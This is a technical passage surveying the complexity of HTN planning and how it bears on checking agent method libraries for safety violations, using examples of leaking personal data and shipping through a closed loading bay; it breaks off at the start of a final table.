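Plan existence becomes decidable if the hierarchy limits either recursion or interleaving. The table uses results from Erol and colleagues and the tight bounds in two papers by Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* and *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion (Extended Abstract)*. In an acyclic hierarchy, no task can reappear in its own decomposition. In a regular hierarchy, each network has at most one compound task, which comes after all the other tasks. In a tail-recursive hierarchy, a task can reappear only through the last subtask of a method.

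| Hierarchy | Total order, no variables | Partial order, no variables | Total order, variables | Partial order, variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | PSPACE | NEXPTIME | EXPSPACE | 2-NEXPTIME |
| Regular | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Tail-recursive | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE | 2-EXPSPACE |
| Any recursion | EXPTIME | undecidable | 2-EXPTIME | undecidable |
| Any recursion, with task insertion | PSPACE | NEXPTIME | EXPSPACE | 2-NEXPTIME |

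PSPACE and EXPSPACE stand for polynomial and exponential memory, and EXPTIME for exponential time. NEXPTIME is exponential time for a machine that can guess a solution and then check it. The prefix "2-" makes the bound doubly exponential. Every decidable entry is a completeness result, meaning that the problem is among the hardest in its class.

These results are about plan existence, but a small change to the hierarchy turns a safety check into a plan existence problem. The change adds an action called leak, a copy of send that also requires "personal" and also makes a new fact, "leaked", true. For every send in a method, it adds a copy of the method with leak in place of that send, and it makes "leaked" a goal. The new hierarchy has a plan exactly when the old one allows a complete plan that sends personal data. The copied methods have the same shape as the originals, so the new hierarchy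 is in the same row of the table as the old one.

Partial order makes planning harder because the planner has to keep more unfinished tasks in memory. For tail-recursive hierarchies with k initial tasks, at most r subtasks per method and h levels, Alford and colleagues show that the number of tasks in memory is at most k + r × h under total order and k × rʰ under partial order. With one initial task, five subtasks per method and six levels, these limits are 31 and 15,625 tasks.

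Acyclic hierarchies allow only finitely many plans, but those plans can be extremely long. If each of 30 tasks has a method that replaces it with two copies of the next, the first task produces 2³⁰ actions, more than a billion. Checking a hierarchy by listing its plans is therefore impractical even when the hierarchy is acyclic.

Task insertion lets a planner add actions that no method has produced. Geier and Bercher showed in 2011 that this makes plan existence decidable, and Alford and colleagues later tightened their bound. The planner never needs recursion, because it can insert the actions that recursion would have supplied. Insertion can only enlarge the set of plans, so if no plan with insertion breaks a rule, no plan without it does either. The resulting safety test always terminates, but it gives another false alarm for Report, since a planner could insert collect just before send.

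A small difference in how a class is defined can make its problem undecidable. Tang and Bercher point out that Erol and colleagues defined "regular" more broadly than later papers do, allowing the single compound task to stand anywhere as long as it had a fixed order relative to all the other tasks. If the initial network also has this form, the problem is PSPACE-complete under both definitions. If the initial network is unrestricted, the problem stays in PSPACE under the narrower condition on methods but becomes undecidable under the broader one.

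In *Barely Decidable Fragments of HTN Planning*, Dekker and Behnke allowed one compound task per network but let the other tasks interleave with it. They proved that plan existence is then decidable but Ackermann-complete, so the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, even with a single compound task and two methods.

### Plans as strings

Höller and colleagues treated the plans of a hierarchy as a formal language, in which actions are the letters and each executable linearisation of a solution is a string. This language is the intersection of two simpler ones, the set of all action sequences that the methods can produce and the set of all executable action sequences.

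A finite automaton can recognise the second language, using one state for each set of facts and a dead state for sequences in which some precondition fails. The type of the first language depends on the methods. Under total order it is context-free, and so is its intersection with the second language. Acyclic hierarchies give finite languages. Without restrictions, the plans form a context-sensitive language. An algorithm can always decide whether a given string belongs to such a language, but no algorithm can always decide whether the language contains any strings. Likewise, plan verification is decidable without restrictions, but plan existence is not.

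In 2016, Höller, Behnke and colleagues described this correspondence in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*: a plan exists exactly when the language is not empty. An algorithm can decide this for any context-free language, which makes a safety check possible for totally ordered hierarchies. The check builds an automaton that accepts the sequences that break the rule and intersects it with the grammar. If the intersection is empty, every plan is safe.

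### Any number of reports

Let Reports be a new compound task with two methods. One replaces it with Report, and the other replaces it with Report followed by Reports. Reports therefore stands for one or more reports in a row, all using the same file. At first, Report has only one method, with-redaction.

The automaton needs only four states besides the dead one. It doesn't need to track "sent", because no precondition or rule uses that fact. The table gives the next state after each action, and "stuck" marks an action whose precondition does not hold.

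| Current state | collect | redact | send |
|---|---|---|---|
| no file | personal | stuck | stuck |
| clean | personal | clean | clean |
| personal | personal | clean | broken |
| broken | broken | broken | broken |

To intersect the grammar with this automaton, we make a table of the states each task can lead to from each starting state. Erol and colleagues used this kind of table to prove that plan existence is decidable under total order. From "no file", with-redaction passes through "personal" and ends in "clean". It also ends in "clean" when it starts from "personal" or "clean", so Report always leads to "clean".

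Reports can be either a single Report or a Report followed by Reports, and both lead to "clean". Another round adds nothing, so the calculation is complete. No sequence leads from "no file" to "broken", so all the infinitely many plans for Reports are safe.

If we restore the method direct, Report can go from "no file" to "personal" and then to "broken", and the check returns the violating plan collect, send. This violation is visible in a single Report, but others appear only when one report follows another. For an example, we delete direct again and add two methods, prefetch and resend. Prefetch is collect, redact, send, collect, so that the data for the next report is ready early. Resend is a single send of the existing file.

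| Starting state | with-redaction | prefetch | resend |
|---|---|---|---|
| no file | clean | personal | stuck |
| clean | clean | personal | clean |
| personal | clean | personal | broken |

From "no file", one Report can lead to "clean" or "personal" but never to "broken", so each of the three methods passes a check on a single Report. In the second round of the calculation, a Report that ends in "personal" can come before one that uses resend. The resulting plan is collect, redact, send, collect, send, which sends the new personal data. The library is unsafe only because it contains both prefetch and resend.

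The table for the calculation has an entry for each task and each pair of states, so its size depends mainly on the number of facts. With 20 facts there may be about a million states and a trillion pairs. The table can be smaller than this, because facts that don't matter, such as "sent", can be left out and many combinations of facts are unreachable. In the worst case, though, an exact check still needs exponential time. Alford and colleagues proved this by encoding machines that accept an input only if every branch of their computation accepts. In the encoding, a method carries out one step, calls itself to check everything that follows, undoes the step and moves on to the next branch. Approximating what each task can do to the world takes only polynomial time but cannot decide every case.

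Many practical hierarchies can be represented by something simpler than a context-free grammar. In *The Toad System for Totally Ordered HTN Planning*, Höller (2024) looked for self-embedding tasks, which can reproduce themselves with something on both sides, as S does when it expands to a S b. If a hierarchy has no such tasks, a finite automaton can represent its methods exactly. Most of the totally ordered problems from the 2020 planning competition had none. Once the automaton is part of the planning problem, an ordinary classical planner can search for violations.

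For the remaining problems, Höller's system builds an automaton that accepts every plan the methods can produce, and possibly others. It then runs a plan verifier on any plan the classical planner finds. A safety check could work the same way. If the automaton accepts no unsafe plan, the hierarchy is safe. If it accepts one, the verifier can check whether the hierarchy allows that plan. If the hierarchy doesn't allow it, the search has to continue or end without an answer.

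### Executions that stop halfway

Plan existence covers only complete plans, but an agent can do harm in a plan it never finishes. Suppose a method consists of collect, send, archive, and archive requires an approval that no action can supply. The method has no executable plan, so a check on complete plans would classify it as safe. An agent that followed it would still send the personal data before failing at archive. The automaton for Reports detects such cases because "broken" is permanent and the check ignores whether later actions are executable.

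For partially ordered hierarchies, the corresponding problem is state reachability, which Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) study in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*. The problem is to decide whether some execution can reach a state that contains given facts. The execution may leave tasks undone, but it can't run a task before the tasks that must precede it. To apply this to safety, a program can replace one send at a time with leak and check whether "leaked" is reachable.

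Brand and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even without compound tasks, for networks of separate chains that each have a fixed order but can interleave freely. It remains NP-complete with only five different actions and four reachable states, because the difficulty comes from the number of chains.

They found a polynomial-time algorithm for networks in which the number of reachable states and the width both stay below a constant. The width is the size of the largest set of tasks with no ordering between any two of them, not counting tasks that have no ordering with any other task. For hierarchies with compound tasks, the number of compound tasks at the start, the number of subtasks in a method, and the depth of decomposition must also stay below a constant. If any one of these three can grow freely, the problem is NP-hard even at width 1.

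The algorithm saves a lot of work when Reports run in parallel. If k Reports act on the same file and each follows with-redaction, there are (3k)!/6ᵏ linearisations.

| Reports in parallel | Linearisations | Linearisations that send personal data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,680 | 330 |
| 10 | about 4.4 × 10²⁴ | not counted |

With two Reports, a developer who tried a few random orders would probably miss both violations. With ten, there are too many orders to try them all. The algorithm of Brand and colleagues instead records how far each chain has got and which state the world is in. Each Report has four possible positions, from nothing done to everything done, so ten Reports have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. A program can go through all of them, along with the few states possible for each. But each additional Report multiplies the number of combinations by four, so the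 width has to stay small.

### What the limits mean for agents

A finished decomposition has finitely many actions and therefore finitely many linearisations, so undecidability doesn't affect it. If parallel workers leave too many orders to check, the developer can add ordering constraints until few remain. In the parallel Reports example, making each Report wait for the previous one leaves one order for any given sequence of Reports, and that order is safe.

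Undecidability matters for libraries of methods that agents reuse without a limit on recursion, and for agents that can replan forever. How hard the problem is depends heavily on the form of the loop. An agent that acts, looks at the result and starts again has a method of the form "action, then Work", where Work is the same task that the method decomposes. Tang and Bercher's results show that deciding whether a plan exists for such methods is in PSPACE, and therefore decidable, even if several such agents run in parallel and share facts.

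An agent may instead have to do something after the inner task returns, as in "open a file, do Work, close the file". Each level of nesting then leaves another file to close. Two agents with such methods, running in parallel and affecting the same facts, belong to a class of problems for which no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. Delegation creates the same pattern if a sub-agent can start its own sub-agents and continue when they finish. A fixed limit on nesting, such as the default depth of 1 in Codex, prevents this buildup of unfinished work.

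An orchestrator that starts work without waiting for it to finish creates a separate problem. If it repeatedly launches a fixed set of actions this way, each round adds actions that can interleave with all the earlier ones, which is the pattern in Dekker and Behnke's hardness proof. Limiting how many sets can be unfinished at once keeps the number of situations to check finite.

Developers can also cap the total number of decomposition steps. The hierarchy then allows only finitely many plans, so the check always ends, although it may still take too long. The system must also enforce the cap at run time, because the check does not cover plans that exceed it.

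Any verdict also applies only to the library that was checked. If a model proposes resend for a library that already contains prefetch, the new method passes a check on a single Report, but the library is no longer safe for several reports in a row. The whole library therefore needs a new check after each addition. In a domain with as few states as this one, the check takes two rounds over a small table, so it would be feasible even while an agent is running.

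## Working out what a compound task can do to the world

The exact check of a whole library uses a table of the states each task can lead to, and this table can grow exponentially with the number of facts. A list of the facts each task can change would be much shorter, but standard HTN planning does not provide one, because a compound task changes the world only through the actions at the bottom of its decomposition tree.

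This matters when someone has to judge a plan that is still partly abstract. Suppose an agent proposes the compound tasks "Prepare, then Send". A reviewer can't tell from the names alone whether the file will still hold personal data when Send begins. Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021), in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, showed how to calculate such effects from the tasks' methods.

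### Guaranteed and possible effects

Their definitions cover totally ordered hierarchies and use two sets of states. E(c) contains every state in which at least one way of carrying out the task c is executable. R(s, c) contains every state in which c can end if it starts in s. With s ranging over E(c) and s′ over R(s, c), the facts that c makes true are:

- guaranteed positive effects: (⋂ s′) \ (⋂ s)
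- possible positive effects: ⋃ (s′ \ s)

In the paper's example, a truck moves between places A, B and C. The action drive(x, y) requires at(x), makes at(y) true and makes at(x) false. The compound task get-to(C) has four methods. The truck can drive to C directly from A or from B, or it can first get to A or B by any route and then drive to C.

| Kind of fact | Condition | For get-to(C) |
|---|---|---|
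| Guaranteed positive effect | true after every executable way of doing c, but not in every state that allows c | at(C) |
| Guaranteed negative effect | false after every executable way of doing c | none |
| Possible positive effect | some execution starts without it and ends with it | at(C) |
| Possible negative effect | some execution starts with it and ends without it | at(A), at(B) |
| Mandatory precondition | true in every state that allows c | none |

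The fact at(A) is not a guaranteed negative effect because the definitions cover all sets of facts, including one in which the truck is at both A and B. If it drives from B to C in that state, at(A) remains true, although a real truck that reaches C is no longer at A. Olz and colleagues suggest excluding such impossible states, and they also define effects for one given starting state.

A compound task's mandatory preconditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. For example, if a truck can start from A or from B, neither location is mandatory, but the truck must still be at one of them.

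### The cost of an exact answer

A program can check whether a fact f is a possible positive effect of a compound task c by giving a planner the task c, a starting state in which every fact except f is true, and the goal f. The fact is a possible positive effect exactly when a plan exists. One starting state is enough because preconditions in this formalism only require facts to be true, so extra facts never block an action.

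For a guaranteed effect, the planner must also show that no plan ends with f false. Inferring effects is therefore as hard as deciding whether a plan exists in the same kind of hierarchy. Olz and colleagues proved that inferring effects is PSPACE-complete for acyclic, regular and tail-recursive hierarchies and EXPTIME-complete in general. The same bounds hold for mandatory preconditions.

### A polynomial procedure

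The problem becomes polynomial if we ignore whether actions are executable and look only at which actions occur and in what order. For one fact f, the procedure has four steps:

1. Remove every action that neither makes f true nor makes it false.
2. Mark each compound task that can now decompose into nothing. Start with tasks that have an empty method, then add tasks that have a method with only marked subtasks, until nothing changes.
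3. Read each method from right to left, stop at the first action or unmarked task, and delete everything before it. Whatever stands there always overwrites what came earlier.
4. Find all actions that c can still reach through the shortened methods. If one makes f true, f is a possible positive effect, and if one makes f false, it is a possible negative effect. If only one of these is the case and c is unmarked, the effect is guaranteed.

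Suppose Prepare has two methods. The first is collect followed by redact. The second is collect followed by Prepare again, for when the agent needs more data. For the fact "personal", step 1 removes nothing and step 2 marks nothing. Step 3 shortens the first method to redact and the second to Prepare. Only redact remains reachable, so "personal" is guaranteed to be absent after Prepare, however often the agent collects more data.

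If we add a third method that consists only of collect, the procedure reaches both collect and redact. "Personal" is then both a possible positive and a possible negative effect, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### The direction of the errors

Ignoring preconditions can only add ways of carrying out a task, so it can only add possible end states. The procedure finds possible effects by taking a union over those states, so it may list too many but never misses one. It finds guaranteed effects by taking an intersection, so it may miss some. Any fact it lists as guaranteed holds at the end if the task finishes, although the fact may have been true beforehand.

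Neither error makes the procedure miss a possible effect, so if it doesn't list a forbidden fact, no completed execution of the task can bring that fact about. If it does list the fact, the task may still be safe.

To apply this to Report, we need an ordinary effect that records a leak. We split send into two actions and add the fact "clean", because preconditions here can't require the absence of "personal".

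| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| collect | none | file, personal | clean |
| redact | file | clean | personal |
| send-raw | file, personal | sent, leaked | nothing |
| send-redacted | file, clean | sent | nothing |

Send becomes a compound task with one method for each variant. When Report has only the method with-redaction, "leaked" is not a possible effect of Report under the exact calculation, because send-raw requires "personal" and redact has already removed it. The fast procedure ignores that precondition, so it counts collect, redact, send-raw as a way of carrying out Report and lists "leaked". Restoring the method direct makes this warning correct, but the procedure gives the same output in both cases.

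One remedy is to name the variant in the method, so that with-redaction ends in send-redacted. The procedure then no longer lists "leaked", but whether that result is correct depends on the tool behind the action. If send-redacted calls an ordinary email tool that accepts any file, it can still send an unredacted one.

The other remedy is to use guaranteed effects. In the plan "Prepare, then Send", the procedure shows that Prepare with its two original methods always ends without "personal" and can't cause "leaked". Send therefore can't use send-raw, and the plan is safe. This check takes polynomial time, and nobody has to choose the variant in advance.

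One advantage of the approximation is that it can list harmful effects that the exact calculation misses. The exact definitions exclude methods that can never finish, such as collect, send-raw, archive when nothing can supply the approval for archive. The fast procedure doesn't account for the missing approval, so it still lists "leaked".

The procedure can fail on loops that never end. Suppose a method consists of send-raw, then Watch, and the only method for Watch is to check the inbox and then do Watch again. For "leaked", step 1 removes the inbox check. Watch still can't decompose into nothing, so step 3 keeps it and deletes send-raw. The procedure then finds no leak, though the agent would leak the data before starting the loop.

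*An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks* (Olz, Lodemann and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every task and method can decompose into a finite sequence of actions, an assumption the 2021 paper did not state. The software used in the evaluation removes any tasks and methods that can't beforehand. This is harmless for planning, because such tasks can't be part of a finished plan, but a safety check should reject them because an agent can still start them.

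### Violations that a later action undoes

A task's effects are the differences between the world at its start and at its end, so they leave out what happens in between. Olz and colleagues point out that a fact may become true at some point in every way of carrying out a task without being one of the task's effects.

Suppose we add an action recall, which withdraws a sent message and makes "leaked" and "sent" false. A new method for Report could then be the sequence collect, send-raw, recall, redact, send-redacted. Even the exact calculation would not list "leaked" for this method, because recall always removes it, but the client may have read the message before the recall.

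We solve this with a marker fact, "ever-leaked", which send-raw makes true and no action can make false. Any execution that includes send-raw then ends with the marker set, so the violation becomes an effect of the whole task. The permanent "broken" state in the automaton for Reports works the same way. For a rule about a combination of facts, such as a file being both public and personal, every action that could complete the combination needs its own variant that sets the marker.

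If no action removes a fact, we can also skip step 3 and check whether the task can reach any action that sets it. This also catches the leak that comes before the endless Watch loop. The check is then a search for forbidden actions, but unlike a general list of permitted tools, it gives a separate answer for each task. Inferred effects are more useful when safety depends on what earlier tasks guarantee, as in "Prepare, then Send".

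### Effects that are harmful only together

The list of possible effects doesn't show which of them can occur in the same execution. Suppose a task Purge has two methods, one that deletes the local copy of a file and one that deletes the backup. Both deletions are possible effects, but a single execution of Purge never does both. A checker that used only the list would raise a false alarm when enforcing a rule against losing both copies.

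In *Can They Come Together?*, Olz and Bercher (2023) asked how hard it is to decide whether a task can produce a set of effects at once. With preconditions, this is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. They proved that if we ignore preconditions, the problem is NP-complete for sets of any size, even in acyclic, regular hierarchies whose actions never make anything false.

The proof translates a logical formula into a hierarchy. Each variable becomes a task with two methods, one for true and one for false, and each method adds a fact for every clause that its value satisfies. One execution can produce the facts for all the clauses exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

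Olz and Bercher give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of facts is fixed. For every task, it stores the possible outcomes as tuples with one entry per fact. An entry is 1 if the task makes the fact true, −1 if the task makes it false, and 0 if the task leaves it unchanged. The algorithm combines the tuples of a method's subtasks from right to left, keeping the rightmost nonzero entry for each fact, and repeats this through the hierarchy until no new tuples appear.

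Purge deletes either the local copy or the backup, so its outcomes for the facts "local copy gone" and "backup gone" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A task that runs Purge twice can also produce (1, 1), where both copies are gone. If the backup is already gone at the start, a single Purge can produce the same result, so the check has to take the starting state into account.

The running time is proportional to |C| × |M| × m × k × 3³ᵏ, where |C| and |M| are the numbers of compound tasks and methods, m is the length of the longest method, and k is the number of facts. The factor 3³ᵏ is 729 for two facts and more than 14 million for five. The algorithm reports every combination that occurs, but because it ignores preconditions, it can also report some that never do.

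### Partial order

*On the Efficient Inference of Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks* (Olz and Bercher, 2022) extends the fast procedure to partially ordered methods. Only step 3 changes much. A method may now have several subtasks that could come last, so the procedure begins with every subtask that has no successor. If one of these can decompose into nothing, the procedure also considers its predecessors, except those that must come before an unmarked subtask it has already kept. The running time stays polynomial. If Prepare left collect and redact unordered, either could come last, and the procedure would correctly find no guarantee about "personal".

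Olz and Bercher warn that the results apply to a task only if no other task's actions run in the middle of it. As with the two parallel Reports, a second agent's collect action can put the personal data back before the first agent sends the file, even though each Prepare's guarantee is correct on its own.

The search for actions that set a permanent marker still works when tasks are interleaved, because interleaving changes the order of the actions but can't introduce one that none of the tasks contains. If both methods use send-redacted and the tool enforces its precondition, the first agent's send fails, so nothing leaks.

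### Results on benchmarks

The 2025 evaluation by Olz and colleagues used 26 totally ordered domains from the 2020 and 2023 planning competitions. For the exact calculation, they ran up to three planners on each question, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per planner, and allowed 15 days for each problem. With one exception, they used only the first problem of each domain, because most of the others took too long. Even so, both domains based on Monroe exceeded the limit, and several others remained incomplete. A major difficulty was proving that no plan exists, which most planners are not designed to do.

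The fast procedure finished within 30 minutes on 887 of 953 problems. Its mean time per domain ranged from 0.09 seconds to about four minutes. On some of the larger problems that failed, the parser or the grounding step exceeded the limits before inference began.

The table compares the two calculations for the cases where the exact one finished. The methods column gives the results for each method as if it were the only one for its task.

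| Measure | Tasks | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory preconditions found | 100% | 99.96% |
| Guaranteed negative effects found | 100% | 99.70% |
| Guaranteed positive effects found | 63.67% | 90.66% |
| Listed possible negative effects that can occur | 98.95% | 99.42% |
| Listed possible positive effects that can occur | 78.38% | 88.20% |

The last row matters most for forbidden facts. The procedure listed 2,784 possible positive effects for tasks, but 602 of them could never occur, so more than a fifth would be false alarms if those facts were forbidden. The test problems were planning puzzles and logistics problems, mostly small, and the rate for office tasks could be quite different.

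The procedure missed more than a third of the guaranteed positive effects of tasks. It can miss one when, as in an example from the paper, one method adds a fact and another only requires it and leaves it true. This would happen in Prepare if, alongside the method collect, redact, it had a method that only confirms that the file is already clean. "Clean" holds after either method, but the procedure ignores the confirmation's precondition and finds no guarantee. A developer who wants the fast check to succeed could have the agent redact every time, even when it isn't needed.

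### Declaring effects instead of inferring them

In some planning formalisms, people write preconditions and effects for a compound task, and every method for that task has to fit them. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of `move`, a task that takes an object from one place to another. Its precondition is that the object is at the first place, and its effect is that the object is at the second. Its method consists of `pick` and `place`, which fit because together they take the object from the first place to the second.

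They compare four rules, called legality criteria, for when a method fits its task.

| Criterion | What it requires of a method |
|---|---|
| Downward compatibility | Some step has each declared effect, and some step needs each declared precondition from outside the method. |
| Biundo and Schattenberg | In addition, every order of the steps that can run from the declared preconditions must produce all the declared effects. At least one state must allow every order. |
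| Yang | Any step that would undo a declared effect must come before a step that produces it, with similar rules for preconditions. |
| Young and colleagues | In addition to downward compatibility, a chain of steps, each supplying what the next one needs, must link each declared precondition to some effect and each declared effect to some precondition. |

Downward compatibility is weak, because a later step may remove a declared effect that an earlier step produced. Even under Biundo and Schattenberg's criterion, the declared effects need not all hold together in the final state. The method may also contain compound tasks with undeclared effects, which appear only when the planner decomposes those tasks further.

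The larger problem for safety is that none of the four criteria requires a declaration to list every effect. A method for Report can satisfy the declared effect "sent" and also leak the data. Declaring "not leaked" as an effect doesn't help, because each criterion then requires a step that makes "leaked" false, such as recall, and a method that never leaks doesn't need that step.

A modeller can also satisfy every criterion by declaring no preconditions or effects for a compound task. Bercher and colleagues wrap each action in such a task in their proofs, and conclude that plan existence remains undecidable and plan verification NP-complete under all four criteria. They also stated that verification takes polynomial time without a hierarchy, but *Tight Bounds for Hybrid Planning* (Bercher, Lin and Alford, 2022) corrected this to NP-complete.

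When effects are inferred, a language model that writes methods only has to compose existing tasks and actions. It can't hide an effect by leaving it out of a description, because the effects are inferred from the developers' descriptions of the actions. If the model invented a new action, it would also have to describe that action's effects, and the inference would then rely on the model's description.

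To use declared effects, someone has to state what each task is for. In *ChatHTN* (2025), which combines a planner with ChatGPT, each compound task has preconditions and effects that specify to the model what the task's decomposition should achieve. If the model writes both the declaration and the method, the method can match the declaration even when both are wrong.

Developers can combine the approaches by declaring what each task must achieve and which other facts it may change, then letting the model write the method. Olz and colleagues note that their algorithms can verify declared effects and find missing ones. A method would pass if its inferred guaranteed effects included everything the task must achieve and its inferred possible effects included nothing beyond the declared changes.

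## Conditions on methods and when they are tested

Methods can have their own conditions, which a developer might use to write safety rules. For example, a company could allow a method for sending a file only while the file contains no personal data. Whether such a rule works depends on when the condition has to hold, which planning systems define in two ways. The two definitions agree if everything happens in a fixed order, but if tasks interleave, a plan can satisfy the definition in the standard input language and still break the rule.

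### Constraints in the original formalism

In the formalism of Erol and colleagues, every task network includes a formula that its plans must satisfy. The formula can contain four kinds of constraint besides equality between variables. In the table, n and n′ are tasks and l is a fact or its negation.

| Constraint | Notation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | n ≺ n′ | n ends before n′ starts |
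| Before | (l, n) | l holds just before the first action of n |
| After | (n, l) | l holds just after the last action of n |
| Between | (n, l, n′) | l holds in every state from the end of n to the start of n′ |

The formula can combine constraints with "and", "or" and "not".

A constraint tests whether a condition holds but does not make it true. In one of Erol and colleagues' examples, a method for getting to New York by car requires the traveller to have a driving licence already. If the method listed the licence as a goal instead, the planner could look for a way to get one. An agent's method that needs an approval should likewise use a constraint, so that the planner does not look for a way to get the approval.

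When a method replaces a task, the task's constraints pass to its subtasks. A before constraint then applies to the subtask that starts first, and an after constraint to the one that ends last. A between constraint stops at the first action of the later task, which can leave a gap. Suppose a method for Report requires "clean" to hold from redact until Send, and Send decomposes into writing a cover note and emailing the file. The constraint ends just before the cover note, so another agent's collect action can occur between the note and the email. To prevent this, the method for Send needs its own between constraint.

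HDDL, the standard input language, keeps much less of this. A method can order its subtasks, require variables to be equal or different, and have one precondition for the method as a whole. Höller and colleagues wanted a core that many planners could support, and suggested richer constraints as a later extension. *HDDL 2.1* (Pellier, Albore and colleagues, 2023) proposed restoring the before, after and between constraints and adding conditions on the states a plan passes through. Ondrčková and Barták knew of only one verifier that handled all four kinds of constraint (*On Semantics of Hierarchical Planning Domain Models with Decomposition Constraints*, 2023).

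### Two meanings of a method precondition

The planner SHOP2, a successor to SHOP, builds a plan in the order an agent will execute it, so the current state is always available during planning. According to *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003), the planner tests a method's precondition in the current state when it uses that method to decompose a task. It must then continue with one of the method's subtasks, and so on down the hierarchy until it reaches an action. Decomposing a task doesn't change the state, so the precondition still holds immediately before the method's first action.

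Their example has two packages and two trucks. To transport the first package, the planner picks truck 1, which is available. It must then keep working on that task until it has added the action that reserves truck 1. Truck 1 is then unavailable for the second package, so the planner has to use truck 2. If it could switch tasks between checking that truck 1 is available and reserving it, it might assign both packages to the same truck. Programmers call this kind of error a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

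HDDL instead turns a method's precondition into an auxiliary action that has the same precondition and no effects. This action must come before all the method's subtasks, but other tasks may run between it and the first subtask, so the precondition only has to hold at some earlier point. Höller and colleagues knew about this weakness but chose the definition because planners could support it easily, while the stricter one seemed to need special support in each planner. They also observed that people mostly use method preconditions to guide the search. Ondrčková and Barták see little practical use for a condition that may no longer be true when the task begins.

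The choice also affects verification, because verifiers based on parsing generally use the first-action reading, while those that translate verification into a planning problem follow HDDL. Two verifiers can therefore give different results for the same plan and hierarchy even if neither has a bug.

### Shipping through a closed bay

Harrison Oates compares the two readings in *But It Was True When I Checked*. A robot has to ship an order and carry out maintenance on its loading bay, with no ordering between the two tasks. Maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it.

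```
Ship             (precondition: bay open)
├── Transfer     (precondition: bay open)
│   ├── load
│   └── dispatch     after load
└── label            in any order with Transfer

Maintain
├── close
└── reopen           after close
```

Oates uses letters for the three shipping actions, and the names in the tree are stand-ins. None of the five actions has a precondition. Load must come before dispatch, and close before reopen, so there are 5!/(2! × 2!) = 30 linearisations.

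HDDL accepts all 30, because both checks can run at the very beginning, while the bay is open. One of the accepted plans is:

1. check the precondition of Ship
2. check the precondition of Transfer
3. close
4. load
5. dispatch
6. label
7. reopen

The goods go through a closed bay. Nothing fails when a program executes this plan in the model, because both checks pass and the load action has no precondition of its own. An operator watching only for errors would miss the violation.

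The first-action reading rejects 11 of the 30 linearisations. In ten of them, load comes between close and reopen. In the other, the order is close, label, reopen, load, dispatch, so label, the first action of Ship, happens while the bay is closed.

Some of the remaining 19 plans still break the rule. In the sequence load, close, dispatch, reopen, both methods start while the bay is open, so both preconditions hold when required, but the robot dispatches the goods while the bay is closed. Label can go in any of five places in this sequence, so five of the 19 accepted plans have this fault. If the rule is meant only to prevent loading and dispatching through a closed bay, the first-action reading is also too strict in one case, because it rejects the plan in which only label happens during the closure.

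### Translating the first-action reading

The stricter reading used to require a planner that supported it directly. Several papers had listed translating it into ordinary HTN planning as an open problem. Oates solved this problem with a translation that uses only ordinary actions, methods and orderings.

A method's first action may be several levels down, and different subtasks may produce it in different plans. The translation therefore replaces each method with one variant for each subtask that could come first. Each variant marks its subtask, which must then supply the first action. For example, Ship gets one variant that marks Transfer and another that marks label.

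If the marked subtask is compound, it must pass this obligation on to one of its own subtasks. The translation therefore makes two copies of every compound task, a normal copy with no obligation and a "first" copy that must supply the first action for a method higher up, whose check has already run.

Two new facts, "free" and "lock", stop other tasks from acting between a check and the marked action. Exactly one is true at any time, and "free" is true at the start.

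| Action in the translated hierarchy | Requires in addition | Change to the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a method of a normal copy | the method's precondition, free | free becomes lock |
| Check for a method of a "first" copy | the method's precondition, lock | none |
| Marked action | lock | lock becomes free |
| Any other action | free | none |

Suppose load is to be the first action of both Ship and Transfer. The check for Ship sets the lock, the check for Transfer runs while it is set, and load releases it. Close can't run while the lock is set, because it needs "free". If close runs before the check for Ship, that check fails until reopen has run. Oates listed all solutions of the translated example and found exactly the 19 linearisations allowed under the first-action reading.

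The lock doesn't have to record which method set it, because only that method can release it, however many methods the plan uses. While the lock is set, only inner checks and marked actions can run. If a method hasn't started, its inner checks and marked actions must wait for its opening check, which requires "free". Those of earlier methods have already run.

Oates checked the main result in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorem concerns grounded hierarchies, which have no variables. Deleting the checks from the translated plans leaves exactly the action sequences that the first-action reading allows in the original hierarchy. Oates also used Lean to check the argument about the lock and the proof that HDDL accepts every plan the first-action reading accepts. The paper proves other results only in writing, including the match with SHOP2's search rule and the bounds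 on the size of the translation.

The translated hierarchy is at most quadratically larger than the original, and at most linearly larger when it is totally ordered. If the original is acyclic, regular or tail-recursive, so is the translation. The complexity bounds on plan existence for these classes therefore also apply to hierarchies with first-action preconditions.

The translation mainly helps programs that search for plans. If an agent supplies a finished plan and a decomposition tree with numbered leaves, a verifier can apply the first-action reading directly. For each method in the tree, the verifier finds the earliest action below that method and tests the method's precondition in the state just before that action.

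A verifier that uses HDDL's reading by mistake may accept a single plan that the stricter first-action reading would reject. With the same mistake, a search for unsafe plans in a whole hierarchy also considers plans that the stricter reading rules out, so it may raise false alarms but won't miss a violation that the stricter reading allows.

Empty methods can let a robot act after a method's precondition has stopped holding. Suppose Ship starts with a task Wrap, followed by load, and Wrap has an empty method for goods that are already wrapped. Like SHOP2, the translation treats the empty method as a step that does nothing, and this step counts as the first action of Ship. The step can run while the bay is open, and the bay can then close before the robot loads the goods. A developer can avoid this by writing two methods for Ship, one with a wrapping action and one that starts with load. Oates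 leaves open whether a similar translation could require the precondition to hold before the first action that does something. Extending the lock to after and between constraints is also an open problem.

### What each remedy can express

Under both readings, the condition is tested at or before the start of a method, but a later action may cause the harm. The next table compares other ways to write the rule for the same five actions. Its last column counts accepted plans in which load or dispatch happens while the bay is closed.

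| Rule | Plans accepted | Accepted plans that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
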